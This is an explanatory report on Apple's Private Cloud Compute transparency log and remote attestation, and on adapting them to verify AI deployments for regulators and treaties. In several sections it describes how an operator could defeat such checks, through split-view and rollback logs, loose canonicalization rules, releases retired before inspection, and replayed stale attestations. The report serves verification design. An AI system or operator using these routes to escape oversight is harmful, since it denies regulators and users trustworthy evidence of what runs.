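# Apple Private Cloud Compute's public transparency log as a model for verifiable AI attestation

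## What Apple built, and the question of copying it for AI governance

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is Apple's system for running AI requests that are too demanding for the models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Outsiders can inspect the software its servers run. Before a device sends a request, it checks cryptographic evidence of what software the server has loaded, and it sends nothing if that software is missing from a public list. Governments that want to regulate AI may also need to know what an AI company's servers are running, and at present they mostly have to ask the company.

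### The problem Apple set out to solve

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient hold the keys, so a messaging company cannot read the messages it carries. A cloud AI service cannot work that way, because the model has to process the unencrypted request to answer it. When someone asks Apple's Mail app to summarise a message, the text goes to a server. Whether the server then deletes the text depends on its software, because no cryptographic protocol can force deletion, as *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) points out.

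Users cannot see the software running on a provider's servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced the system, lists several ways a provider can break a privacy promise without meaning to. An update may add routine logging that captures private text. A load balancer, the machine that spreads incoming traffic across servers, may record thousands of requests in full while engineers look for a fault. An administrator who logs in during an outage to recover a server's data may copy users' data along with it, and criminals steal administrators' passwords to get the same access. Outside researchers would not notice any of this, because providers rarely disclose what software they run. Open-source software would not solve the problem either. Apple acknowledged that some specialised checking mechanisms existed, but no widely deployed one let a phone confirm that a server was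 running the published version and not an altered copy.

### Five requirements and three acts

Apple set five requirements for PCC, including "stateless computation". Under this requirement, the server uses a person's data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards, not even in logs or for debugging, and nobody at Apple can see the data while the model is working on it. To help enforce this, a security chip in each server, the Secure Enclave, makes new random encryption keys for the data volume at every restart and does not save the old ones, so whatever the server wrote there before becomes unreadable.

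"Enforceable guarantees" means the protection must come from technical limits an engineer can analyse, not from company policy. PCC therefore cannot depend on components outside the protected servers for this protection. The load balancers, for instance, hold no keys that could decrypt a request.

Apple's rule of "no privileged runtime access" denies its own staff any special way into the servers, even in an emergency. Apple left remote shells and interactive debugging tools off the servers and allows only pre-specified logs and metrics to leave them. Staff also cannot widen their access by loading extra software onto a running machine.

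"Non-targetability" is meant to protect against an attacker who wants one particular person's data. Apple assumes that a sophisticated attacker might physically compromise a few machines, and it tries to make those machines useless against a chosen victim, so that the attacker would need a breach large enough that people would probably notice. Another company's relay hides the device's internet address. Each request carries a single-use credential that does not identify the user. The device encrypts the request for a subset of the servers, which the load balancer picks without knowing whose request it is.

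The remaining requirement, "verifiable transparency", is the one that Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* singles out as setting PCC apart from other server-based AI. Researchers must be able to test the privacy guarantees for themselves, and they must also be able to confirm that the software in production is the software they examined. Apple tries to meet this requirement by doing three things:

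1. It publishes the software. Each release, meaning one complete version of the server software, gets an entry in a transparency log, a public record built so that nobody can remove or change an entry without detection.
2. It has devices check the servers. An iPhone encrypts its request only for servers that can prove they are running a release from the log.
3. It lets outsiders inspect. Anyone may download the published software, run it on a Mac and look for flaws, and Apple pays for important findings.

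The public list, the device's check and expert inspection each depend on the other two. The check establishes only that the server is running software on the list, which gives little assurance unless competent people have inspected that software. Without the check, the servers could be running something else, and the inspection would give little assurance either.

### From Apple's data centres to Google's

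Apple announced PCC on 10 June 2024 and opened it to all researchers on 24 October, after giving auditors and selected researchers early access. The October release included a technical security guide, source code for some key components, and the Virtual Research Environment, a set of tools that runs the server software in a virtual machine on a Mac. Apple also offered rewards for finding vulnerabilities, with maximums ranging from $50,000 for an accidental disclosure of data to $1 million for a remote attack that lets the attacker run any code with any permissions.

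For two years PCC ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's buildings. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that new workloads would run in Google's data centres on Nvidia GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI, alongside Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. The five requirements stayed the same, and Apple kept control of the software. Its devices trust only PCC software that Apple has approved, whoever owns the building. Not all the protections were in place on the first day, and Apple said it would phase them in over a summer preview period. Google Cloud says the two companies engineered an open-source host stack, the layer of software underneath Apple's, so that outsiders could inspect it too.

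### The basic concepts

PCC and the governance schemes that resemble it draw on a small stock of ideas from computer security.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint calculated from a digital file of any size. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one.

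A *digital signature* ties a statement to whoever holds a particular secret key. The holder computes the signature with the secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it but cannot forge a new one. If a phone maker signs the hash of each software update, every phone can tell a genuine update from one that someone altered on the way.

A *measurement* is a hash that identifies exactly which software or firmware (the low-level code that starts and controls the hardware) a machine has loaded. *Attestable Audits* (2025) extends the idea to AI safety tests. Its prototype loads a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), the test code and the test data into a protected environment, runs the test there, and publishes the score with hashes of all three. If the developer later changes even one weight, the model's hash changes, which shows that the old score belongs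 to a different model. The prototype ran three standard safety benchmarks this way, at about 22 times the cost of running the model on a GPU.

A *root of trust* is a key or component that must be trustworthy for every later check to be valid. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a GPU design, taken from a RAND report, in which the manufacturer fuses secret keys onto the chip in the factory. Everything the chip later signs depends on those keys, so anyone who extracted one could sign a false measurement that looked exactly like a true one. For PCC on Apple's own hardware, Apple names the server, with the Secure Enclave inside it, as the root of trust.

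*Remote attestation* is a signed statement from hardware that shows a distant party which measurements the hardware holds. *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, gives the example of a chatbot that people consult about their health. When a user connects, the processor signs a report containing the hash of the chatbot's code and that service's public key. The user's software checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's maker, compares the hash with the one it expects, and only then encrypts the conversation with that key. The key has to be inside the signed report because otherwise an attacker could forward a genuine report from an honest machine while reading the conversation on another one. In PCC, according to Husain and Nguyen's *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (2026), the device proceeds only if the attestation is valid and the measurement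 in it appears in the log.

*Confidential computing* uses hardware to isolate and encrypt a workload so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. The isolated area is usually called a trusted execution environment, or TEE. If the health chatbot runs in a rented data centre, a technician there who copies the server's memory gets only encrypted data, because the keys never leave the processor. PCC's original servers depend instead on Apple's own chips and a stripped-down operating system, and Apple added Nvidia's and Intel's confidential computing when it moved some of the work to Google. In both cases the hardware keeps other people out of the workload, but it does not establish whether the code inside deserves trust, which is the question Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues raise in their title.

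### What a regulator or a rival state would want to know

Most rules on advanced AI apply to training, the long computation that produces a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that such thresholds don't restrict inference, when the finished model answers requests, even though longer reasoning, repeated sampling and agent software can make the model considerably more capable at that stage. To oversee a model in use, a regulator would need information about the servers running it.

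A state that had signed an AI treaty with a rival would need such facts too, and would have less reason to take the other side's word for them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe a "Prover" trying to demonstrate that it has kept the rules and a "Verifier" who checks. The Verifier has to confirm that the AI work the Prover declares is as described and follows the rules, and that the Prover is doing no undeclared work, in known data centres or hidden ones. They are concerned with activity on the scale of thousands of high-end chips running for months, and they want the checks to keep weights, data and code confidential. Much of attestation's appeal comes from this need for confidentiality, since a hash can identify a model without revealing it.

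PCC protects a user from the operator, the party that owns and runs the servers. A governance scheme would check the operator itself.

A governance claim is a statement about AI activity that a regulator or treaty partner wants proved. Three examples, with short names:

- The same-model claim: this server is running the model that passed the required evaluation.
- The safeguards claim: every request to this model goes through the agreed safeguards, such as a filter on dangerous requests.
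- The no-large-training claim: this set of chips has not taken part in a training run above the agreed size.

The same-model claim is the closest to what PCC already does. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest running a model's code and weights inside a TEE on Nvidia GPUs and confirming that the deployed versions match the ones evaluated, though they warn that existing chips may not be secure against a well-resourced state. Baker and colleagues describe a more cooperative use, in which a country has promised to share a particular model with others and the recipients want to be sure that the answers they get come from that model and not a weaker one.

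The safeguards claim appears in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which gives the example of measures to prevent military use of a model. Such a rule can often be written as a requirement on inputs and outputs. For example, the operator must filter out certain requests or run a second check on each answer before sending it.

A report from one server on one afternoon cannot establish that no large training run took place. Article VII of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have an international body verify that chips are not doing prohibited work of this kind. One proposed method is "compute accounting", in which the operator produces a verifiable record of everything its chips did over a period. The verifier, the party that checks the evidence and acts on the result, then adds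 up the records to see whether enough unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden run.

Any of these claims would have to be provable on the hardware that AI companies use, which is mostly Nvidia's. *global ai compute capacity doubles every seven months* (January 2026) reported an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, that Nvidia chips supplied more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. That share may have changed since. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that the total computing power of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, shipped per quarter had doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, reaching the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 processors. An earlier count in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put all the AI chips sold until then, from every maker it tracked, at the equivalent of a little over 15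 million H100s.

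## Publishing server software in a log that cannot be quietly changed

Before a phone can refuse unlisted software, Apple has to publish the list, PCC's transparency log, in a form that Apple itself cannot later change. Anyone copying the scheme for AI governance would have to build such a log first, because a measurement from a distant data centre is only a string of characters until there is a fixed public value to compare it with.

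### What a release contains

Apple has committed to publishing every production image of the PCC software, including the operating system, the applications and all relevant executables. The lowest layer is the boot firmware, which runs first when a server starts. It includes iBoot, the program that loads the operating system, and sepOS, the Secure Enclave's operating system. Apple publishes both in plaintext for PCC, which it had not done for any earlier platform. Researchers need them because a back door in the boot firmware could invalidate anything they establish about the layers above.

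The operating system, a cut-down relative of iOS and macOS, comes next, followed by the applications. Apple distributes the applications in cryptexes, sealed disk images that a server can load alongside the operating system without altering it. ConductAtlas, a service that archives changes to companies' published documents, captured a revision of Apple's PCC Security Guide on 7 July 2026. Its *Change record* (2026) lists 45 added sentences, and the revised guide's table of contents covers applications for speech synthesis, image generation, and video analysis for home security cameras, as well as an agent that uses tools on other PCC servers. Each of these adds code for people outside Apple to read.

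A release also has trust caches, which are lists of the hashes of programs that may run. A PCC server runs a program only if its hash is in a trust cache that Apple has signed and approved for that server. The Secure Enclave loads the cache in a way that prevents changes while the server is running, and the server cannot generate new machine code during that time. The trust caches therefore list every program the server can run, so anyone who hashes them has indirectly hashed all of those programs.

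### From a boot ticket to one measurement

An Apple server will start only with a signed ticket, a file in Apple's Image4 format that holds the hash of each component the machine may load. Apple normally makes each ticket for one chip and includes the chip's identity number, and often a random value that prevents anyone from reusing an old ticket. Two servers with identical software therefore have different tickets, so hashing the unmodified tickets would produce a different measurement for each server.

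Apple deals with this by "canonicalization", which means rewriting each ticket in a standard form. The guide has an appendix on constructing a release from a ticket this way. In a simplified example, server A's ticket contains chip number 1001, random value 7f, bootloader hash b1, operating system hash c2 and trust cache hash d3. Server B's ticket contains chip number 1002, random value 3a and the same three hashes. Removing the chip numbers and random values leaves b1, c2, d3 in both tickets, so hashing them gives the same measurement for both machines. If Apple then changes one byte of an application, the trust cache hash changes, and so does the release hash.

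Whoever writes the canonicalization rule decides what counts as the same software. If the rule drops a field, the operator can vary that field from server to server without changing the measurement. It would be sensible for a governance scheme to publish the full rule and have the verifier apply it to raw tickets, instead of accepting measurements the operator has computed.

Besides its programs, a PCC server's behaviour depends on settings that Apple can change while the server is in use and on "assets" that Apple distributes from the cloud. Husain and Nguyen warn that an entry in the log does not automatically establish the privacy properties of every such setting, asset or model. This matters more to a regulator than to an iPhone user, because the weights of an AI model and the rules of many safety filters are data. Apple protects model files against alteration with the same mechanism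 it uses for code, but this is weaker than a public log entry from which an outsider could tell that the model had changed.

Logs can hold more than code. Apple, for example, keeps an append-only ledger of the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes a system that gathers statistics from many people's devices. The system logs data access policies as well as program binaries, so outsiders can list every policy a device might ever accept. A log for AI governance would probably need separate entries for the server software, the weights, and the configuration of any required safeguards.

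### Ninety days

Apple logs the measurement first, then publishes the binaries within 90 days or by the time the relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. If Apple logged a release on 1 March, the binaries would be due by 30 May, or by 20 March if the related updates came out that day.

Apple's launch post gives no reason for the delay, but a plausible one is that the server software shares its foundations with iOS and macOS. An attacker who compared an old server binary with a new one might find a flaw that Apple had just repaired, and the same flaw might still be present on many phones. Waiting for the phone update would let Apple release the fix for phones before attackers could make that comparison.

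A release can handle private requests for up to three months before any outsider can examine it. Apple could not later publish a cleaner version in its place, because that version's hash would not match the one in the log. But if Apple replaced its server software every 60 days and no related update triggered earlier publication, each release could be retired before any outsider had examined it.

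Apple calls its promise of publication an enforceable guarantee, but by Apple's description, a device checks only that a release is listed in the log. If Apple missed the 90-day deadline for publishing the binaries, devices would still accept the release, and people reading the log would have to notice the missing binaries and complain. Apple has promised to publish all binaries for the servers in Google's data centres, but its June 2026 announcement gives no deadline.

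### How the log's structure exposes changes

Transparency logs generally use a Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle. The idea is to combine hashes in pairs until only one is left, called the root, which depends on every entry in the log. Suppose a log has four releases, and their hashes are a, b, c and d:

```
               root = H(P, Q)
              /              \
       P = H(a, b)        Q = H(c, d)
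        /      \           /      \
       a        b         c        d
   release 1 release 2 release 3 release 4
```

H(a, b) means the hash of a and b joined together. The log's operator signs and publishes the root. If anyone altered release 2, b would change, and so would P and the root. The new root would not match the signed one.

An *inclusion proof* lets a verifier confirm that a release is in the log without downloading the whole list. To prove that release 3 is there, the operator supplies d and P. The verifier already has c, the measurement it wants to check. It computes H(c, d) to get Q, then H(P, Q) to get the root, and compares the result with the root the operator signed. Anyone trying to pass off an unlisted release would have to find hashes that combine into that same root, and nobody has a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

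The proof grows slowly. Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof, so a log with n entries needs about log<sub>2</sub>(n) hashes. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof takes 10 hashes (320 bytes) for 1,024 entries, 20 hashes (640 bytes) for a million, and 31 hashes (992 bytes) for two billion.

A *consistency proof* shows that a newer version of the log still contains the older version, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose a researcher saved the root, P, when the log had two releases. The log now has four, and the operator supplies Q. The researcher computes H(P, Q) and gets the new root, which is possible only if the first two entries are the same as before. If the operator had replaced release 2, the left half of the tree would have a different hash, and H(P, Q) would not match the new root.

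When the old log is not exactly half of the new one, the proof needs a few more hashes. Going from three entries to four takes c, d and P. The researcher first computes H(P, c), which should equal the old root, and then H(P, H(c, d)), which should equal the new one. These proofs also need only about log<sub>2</sub>(n) hashes.

Anyone with a suitable Mac can run such checks. The research tools that Apple released in 2024 can list the PCC releases, verify the log's consistency and download the binaries for each entry.

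### One log, two histories

Inclusion and consistency proofs apply to a single tree, but an operator can keep two. Suppose Apple, or someone who had taken control of its log, showed researchers a log with releases 1 to 4 and showed certain phones the same log plus a fifth release that leaks users' requests. Both roots would carry valid signatures. The phones would receive a correct inclusion proof for the fifth release, and the researchers would receive correct consistency proofs for the log without it, so neither group could detect the problem on its own.

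*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) calls this a split view and distinguishes it from a rollback, in which the operator replays an older but genuine version of the log to hide recent entries. The paper points out that detecting either one requires someone other than the operator.

PCC's privacy measures make it harder for Apple to show one person a different version of the log, because the relay and the anonymous credentials hide who is asking. They would do much less to stop Apple from showing phones one version and researchers another, if its servers could tell a phone from a research tool.

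The simplest remedy is for readers to compare what they see. Apple does this for a different log, which records the encryption keys of iMessage users. Apple's *Advancing iMessage security* describes how the Messages app puts hashes of the log into the encrypted part of a small percentage of messages, so that the recipient's app can check them against its own copy. An operator could show Alice and Bob different logs undetected only by keeping them, and everyone connected to them, from ever exchanging such a message. The app also verifies on the device that the most important logs are consistent.

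PCC requests go from a phone to a server, not to another phone, so there is no equally convenient channel. A slower version is possible. Dittmar and colleagues mention that users can review the transparency log data on their own devices. If enough people compared the releases recorded there with the public list, they would have a fair chance of catching a broad split, but it seems unlikely that many would do this by hand.

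Witnesses offer more regular protection. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last root it signed. When the operator presents a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and countersigns only if the proof is correct. The verifier then ignores any root without enough countersignatures. A witness does little work because it does not have to read or evaluate the entries.

The number of signatures a verifier requires determines how many witnesses must cheat for two rival histories to pass. Suppose there are five witnesses and a verifier accepts any two signatures. The operator could show one history to witnesses 1 and 2 and another to witnesses 3 and 4, and both histories would pass even though every witness was honest. If the verifier requires three signatures, the two histories need six between them, so at least one witness must have signed both. In general, with n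 witnesses and k required signatures, at least 2k − n witnesses must cheat.

A monitor, unlike a witness, reads every entry and looks for ones that should not be there. Witnesses could all countersign a log that contained spyware, because a spyware entry does not make the log inconsistent. A log still needs witnesses as well as monitors, because a monitor could read every entry for years without discovering that phones were getting another version of the log.

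When Apple released its research tools in October 2024, an engineer who works on Sigsum, a transparency log that spreads trust among several parties, praised the release in an online discussion and asked Apple to add witness countersignatures. Neither Apple's original description of the log nor its June 2026 announcement mentions any. Apple may have arranged for witnesses without publicising it, but a witness that users do not know about is of little use to them. For now it seems safest to treat PCC's log as one that Apple alone runs and no outsider countersigns.

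Apple understands this problem. It forbids operators in its program for web certificate logs from presenting conflicting views of the tree at different times or to different parties. In 2023, Apple acknowledged that only third-party auditors can detect some inconsistencies in the iMessage log. It launched with an internal auditing service while it worked on a plan for public auditing, citing the log's volume of more than two billion entries a week as a reason for starting internally. PCC's log has one entry for each release of server software, so scale is no obstacle to outside witnesses.

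### What web certificates have taught

The web has used public logs of this sort the longest. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to the bank's site. Certificate authorities sign these statements, and a browser will generally accept a certificate for any site from any authority it trusts, so one bad authority can endanger every site. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued a false certificate for Google's domains, and someone used it for weeks to intercept the traffic of people in Iran.

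Certificate Transparency was the response. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes a protocol that lets anyone audit certificate authorities, notice suspect certificates, and audit the logs themselves. Browsers were meant to eventually reject unlogged certificates, forcing the authorities to log every certificate they issued. Chrome and Safari have required logging for new certificates since 2018. PCC borrows this arrangement, with Apple's devices in place of the browser.

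A certificate authority can get a signed promise from a log that it will add a certificate soon, and browsers accept that promise. They do not check every promise against the log and instead require promises from two logs, as Sachde explains on a personal blog. The iMessage app is stricter and verifies that the operator fulfils its promise within 48 hours.

Certificate Transparency logs have exposed rule-breaking by Symantec, a large certificate authority. On 14 September 2015, its Thawte brand issued a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested, and Google found it in the logs within days. Symantec said that its staff had been testing, dismissed several employees, and at first reported 23 improper test certificates. Google and others then found more in the logs, and Symantec reported a further 164 certificates across 76 domains, plus 2,458 for unregistered domains. In January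 2017 Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitoring service, found another batch in the logs. Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's old certificates in stages during 2018, after Symantec had sold the business.

This case is encouraging for anyone designing a governance log. Symantec was one of the biggest certificate authorities, and its first account of what had happened was badly incomplete. The logs let outsiders check that account, and browser makers could penalize Symantec. It helped a great deal that Google was the victim, a monitor of the logs and a browser maker.

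The internet company Cloudflare runs a free service at the address 1.1.1.1 that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. On 3 September 2025, a message on a public mailing list drew attention to certificates for 1.1.1.1 that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had issued without Cloudflare's authorisation. Cloudflare published a review the next day and counted twelve, the earliest from February 2024. Windows trusted Fina's certificates, but Chrome, Firefox and Apple's systems did not. Fina said it had issued the certificates by mistake during internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

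The certificates were in public logs, but nobody acted on them for about a year and a half. Cloudflare was better equipped than almost anyone to notice them, since it sells certificate alerts to its customers. It admitted that its alerts had failed to cover certificates for IP addresses, that it had not filtered the alerts well enough to review them all by hand, and that it had not turned them on for all its domains because they were too noisy.

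Volume explains some of this. According to Apple in 2023, the largest certificate logs had collected about two billion entries over four years, or more than a million a day. Inclusion proofs stay small at that size, but a monitor still has to go through every entry. A log of server releases would be much shorter, and a small team could look at every entry on the day it appeared.

The team would learn very little from looking at the log. Google could immediately recognise a false certificate for google.com because it knew which certificates it had ordered. A PCC entry is essentially a hash, and the hash of a malicious release looks like any other. A monitor could check mechanically whether the binaries were published on time, whether they match the measurement, and whether Apple's release notes account for the entry. To learn more, somebody has to reverse-engineer the software, which is slower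 because researchers cannot rebuild Apple's binaries from source code. Certificates are the easier case, yet the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, says that certificate logs do not themselves prevent an authority from issuing a bad one.

Logs can also break by accident. In 2021 a single bit flipped in a certificate log run by DigiCert, probably because of a hardware fault. DigiCert had already signed a root that no longer matched the data, and it could not repair the tree without contradicting its own signature, so the log had to stop taking new entries. From outside, such an accident can look much like tampering. Shiina and colleagues note the same problem in their own design, where users may be unable to tell a crash or lost data from an attempt to hide something. A treaty that relied on a log would need to specify in advance what each side may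 conclude if the log breaks.

### Logs for other people's software

PCC's log records only Apple's software, for Apple's devices. Several groups have tried to generalize the idea. A *code transparency service* is a public, append-only ledger in which any provider of a confidential computing service can register its code, including updates, dependencies, policies and build tools. Its designers accept that some malicious code will get through, because urgent security patches cannot wait for every user to review them. The service is meant to guarantee that anyone who later becomes suspicious can find out exactly what was running and who was responsible for it.

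The IETF's *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* proposes a standard for this kind of record. The architecture is usually called SCITT, after the Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust working group. The document's eleventh draft was already on the IETF's standards track. In SCITT, an issuer signs a statement about an artefact, such as a piece of software. A transparency service checks the statement against its registration rules, adds it to the log and returns a receipt. Anyone who later receives the statement and receipt can check both without contacting the issuer.

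This separation suits AI governance better than PCC's arrangement, because the issuer need not be the company that runs the servers. A testing laboratory could register a statement that it had evaluated a model with a given hash on a given date, the AI company could register its server releases, and a regulator could register its approvals in the same log. A verifier could require all three before accepting a server. The receipt would still prove only that somebody made the statement, so a careless laboratory could register a worthless evaluation.

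Microsoft protects the log itself in a different way. Its Signing Transparency service uses the Confidential Consortium Framework to run the ledger inside trusted execution environments. The log's operator cannot rewrite the ledger at will, because the protected code controls updates and keeps track of the latest state. IOActive's *Microsoft Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025) includes a finding, rated as informational only, that the way Microsoft built the service on the framework in principle also exposes the framework's own interfaces, including those for managing the ledger's machines and governance. Any assessment of a protected log should therefore cover its administrators' powers.

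Protected hardware also does not prevent split views. An operator could run two copies of the correct ledger software in separate protected environments, record an embarrassing entry in one and show inspectors the other, and both would pass attestation. Shiina and colleagues solve this by giving each ledger a unique key and tying every AI server to one ledger for as long as the server runs. The server reports the ledger's key to users as part of its attested connection, and users accept log records only if the same key has signed them. A governance scheme with several logs would need a similar link, because otherwise a company could record forbidden releases in a log that inspectors never check.

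### Choices for a governance log

Apple writes the PCC software, operates the log, and makes the devices that consult it. Users who already trust Apple with their phones may find this acceptable, but a regulator is unlikely to extend the same trust to an AI company under suspicion. *Confidential Federated Computations* uses Rekor, a log run by an independent non-profit organisation, and treats the log's operator as a potential adversary separate from all the others. Cheating would then require the cooperation of two organisations. Rival states may struggle to find an operator that both accept, but the choice matters less if the witnesses are good enough. A dishonest operator could still refuse to add entries or take the log offline. Apple asks for 99 percent uptime from web certificate logs, which permits more than three and a half days of outage a year, and a governance scheme would need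 a rule on whether AI servers may adopt new software during an outage.

**Who witnesses it.** For a treaty the obvious witnesses are the parties themselves, perhaps with some neutral states or institutes. Raising the number of required signatures makes a split view harder, but it also makes it easier for a few witnesses to paralyse the log by refusing to sign. With five witnesses the trade-off looks like this:

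| Signatures required | Witnesses who must cheat to allow a split view | Refusals that stop the log |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring signatures from four of five witnesses looks like a reasonable compromise if no bloc controls two of the witnesses. If two rivals were the only witnesses and both had to sign, neither could be deceived without its own cooperation, but either could block all of the other's software updates by refusing to sign. The treaty would need a rule for this, such as a deadline for a witness to either sign or produce the inconsistent roots that justify its refusal.

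Apple's bounties reward people who find serious flaws, so a researcher who spends a month examining a sound release earns nothing. Companies also hire reviewers. NCC Group (2025) examined Google's Private AI Compute, a service similar to PCC, including its transparency log and the matching of binaries to it. Such a review covers the system only as it stood during the engagement, so later releases need to be examined too. The 1.1.1.1 case suggests that a general interest in a log's contents is not enough to ensure that someone checks it, even when a company's own reputation is at stake. A governance log should probably have at least one monitor with a budget and a duty to report on every entry by a fixed date. If the operator pays the monitor, somebody else should choose it.

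Apple promises to publish binaries within 90 days of logging them. That delay may be tolerable when the danger is a privacy flaw that Apple did not intend, but it is long for a regulator who suspects deliberate evasion, since a company could do a good deal with an unapproved model in three months. Public release is also much more than a regulator needs, and AI companies would resist it for their weights and server code. The operator could instead deposit the binaries with inspectors when it logs them. The inspectors would recompute the measurement at once, so they would know they held the right files even if a full examination took weeks. The public would see only hashes. From these it could tell how often the company changes its software, but not what the software contains. Emergency patches could run immediately on the same terms, with a short deadline for inspection afterwards. A verifier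 could enforce the deposit by refusing any release whose log entry lacked the inspectors' signed receipt, so the inspectors would have the binaries before the verifier accepted the release.

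## Making devices refuse servers that run unlisted software

In PCC, the verifier is the user's own iPhone, iPad or Mac, which checks each server before sending it a request.

### From the tap to the answer

When someone asks the Mail app on an iPhone to summarise a long message, software on the phone first decides whether the phone's own model can do the job. Dittmar and colleagues, who traced the process on Apple's devices, report that users get no notice of this decision and have no setting that keeps everything on the device. In their tests on macOS 15.4, proofreading and image generation ran locally, while summaries went to PCC. This division has since changed, as Apple's privacy page of September 2026 gives image generation as an example of a task that goes to PCC.

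The phone then needs permission to use the service, because Apple pays for the computing and wants to limit abuse. An ordinary login would tie every request to a name, so Apple uses two kinds of token. The phone identifies itself to an Identity Service, which issues a long-lived "token granting token" for that user and device. The phone presents this token to a second service and receives a batch of one-time tokens, each meant for a single request. *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Mortensen, 2025) compares a one-time token to an anonymous arcade coin. If a phone seems suspicious, the second service can block its long-lived token or issue fewer one-time tokens in exchange for it.

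Both kinds of token rely on blind signatures, which let an issuer sign a number without seeing it. A toy example shows the arithmetic:

1. The issuer publishes the numbers 55 and 3. It keeps a secret exponent, 27, which reverses the effect of cubing a number and taking the remainder after division by 55.
2. The phone picks 7 as its token and 4 as a random disguise. It computes 7 × 4³ = 448 and sends the remainder after division by 55, which is 8.
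3. The issuer raises 8 to the power 27 and returns the remainder, which is 2.
4. The phone removes the disguise. Dividing by 4 in this arithmetic means multiplying by 14, since 4 × 14 = 56 leaves a remainder of 1. The result is 28.

Anyone can check that 28³ = 21,952 leaves a remainder of 7, so 28 is a valid signature on the token 7. The issuer saw only 8 and 2. It cannot link the token to that exchange when the phone later spends it, because a different disguise could have turned another token into the same 8. Real tokens use numbers hundreds of digits long.

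The phone sends its traffic to PCC through a relay, which removes the phone's internet address and cannot decrypt what it forwards. Apple uses two outside companies, Cloudflare and Fastly, for this, according to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*. When the phone requests servers, Apple's load balancer returns a short list of those most likely to be free, and the phone checks each one.

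The phone then encrypts the request with a key, and encrypts ("wraps") that key separately for each server that passed. If the list has eight servers and one fails, the phone makes seven wrapped copies, and the server that failed cannot decrypt the request. The phone sends the one-time token outside the encryption, where Apple's gateway can check it, and the long-lived token inside, so that Apple can act against abuse later. Dittmar and colleagues found that the live service does not enforce every token check that Apple documents.

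One server unwraps the key, runs the model and returns the answer. The program that ran the model deletes the request's data when it finishes, and the server periodically recycles the memory areas used for that data in case any remains. Apple may keep the approximate size of the request and response, the feature involved and the time taken, none of it linked to the user's account.

| Party | What it can see | What the design hides from it |
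|---|---|---|
| Identity Service | The user's account and device | The requests |
| Relay | The phone's internet address | The contents |
| Load balancer and gateway | The one-time token and the model needed | The user, the address and the text |
| Chosen server | The text of the request | The account and the address |

### What a server has to prove

A background program on the device, privatecloudcomputed, accepts a server only if three conditions are met, each of which blocks a different trick.

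The server needs a valid certificate for keys held in its Secure Enclave. Apple issues this certificate after inspecting the hardware. Anyone can run almost the same software in a virtual machine on a Mac, so checking the software alone would not show that a request was going to a real PCC server.

It also needs a valid attestation, signed by that hardware, that contains the measurement of the loaded software. Without the attestation, a genuine server could run any software.

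The measurement must also match a release in the transparency log. Without this check, the phone could confirm exactly what software the server was running, but not that anyone outside Apple could inspect it.

Any such scheme must also ensure that the attestation is recent. As *private ai clouds are the future of inference* recounts, the security firm Trail of Bits found a flaw in Private Processing, Meta's similar system for WhatsApp. Meta's attestations contained nothing to show that they were recent, so an attacker who physically extracted a server's key could have kept reusing an old attestation to impersonate that server. Meta has since fixed this. The usual remedy is for the client to send a random number, which the hardware includes in its signed report.

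Getting fresh evidence for every request takes time. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system, modelled partly on PCC, in which a gateway stores signed attestations and reuses them for a limited period. Attestation then adds a few milliseconds to each request. A longer reuse period saves more time but lets a client rely on older evidence.

### What refusal adds to publication

A company that publishes its server software can still run something else. Under Apple's rule, a server running unlisted software receives no requests it can read. To run spyware on its servers, Apple would have to list it first. The spyware's measurement would stay in the log, and Apple would be obliged to publish the binaries. Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* argues that what matters in PCC is that the user's device, not Apple, decides whether a server is acceptable.

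The rule applies in emergencies too. An engineer who repairs a server's software during an outage must get the new release into the log before devices will use it. Problems with the log or the attestations therefore interrupt Apple's own service.

A device's refusal to send requests puts pressure on Apple only because Apple wants those requests. A regulator usually has no such traffic to withhold, so a governance scheme would need a different consequence for running unlisted software, such as the loss of a licence.

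### Withdrawing a release

Suppose Apple lists a release on 1 March and a researcher finds a serious flaw in it on 10 March. Apple can list a repaired version, but it cannot delete the old entry without detection. If phones accepted every release ever logged, an attacker who controlled a server might run the flawed version in June and still receive requests.

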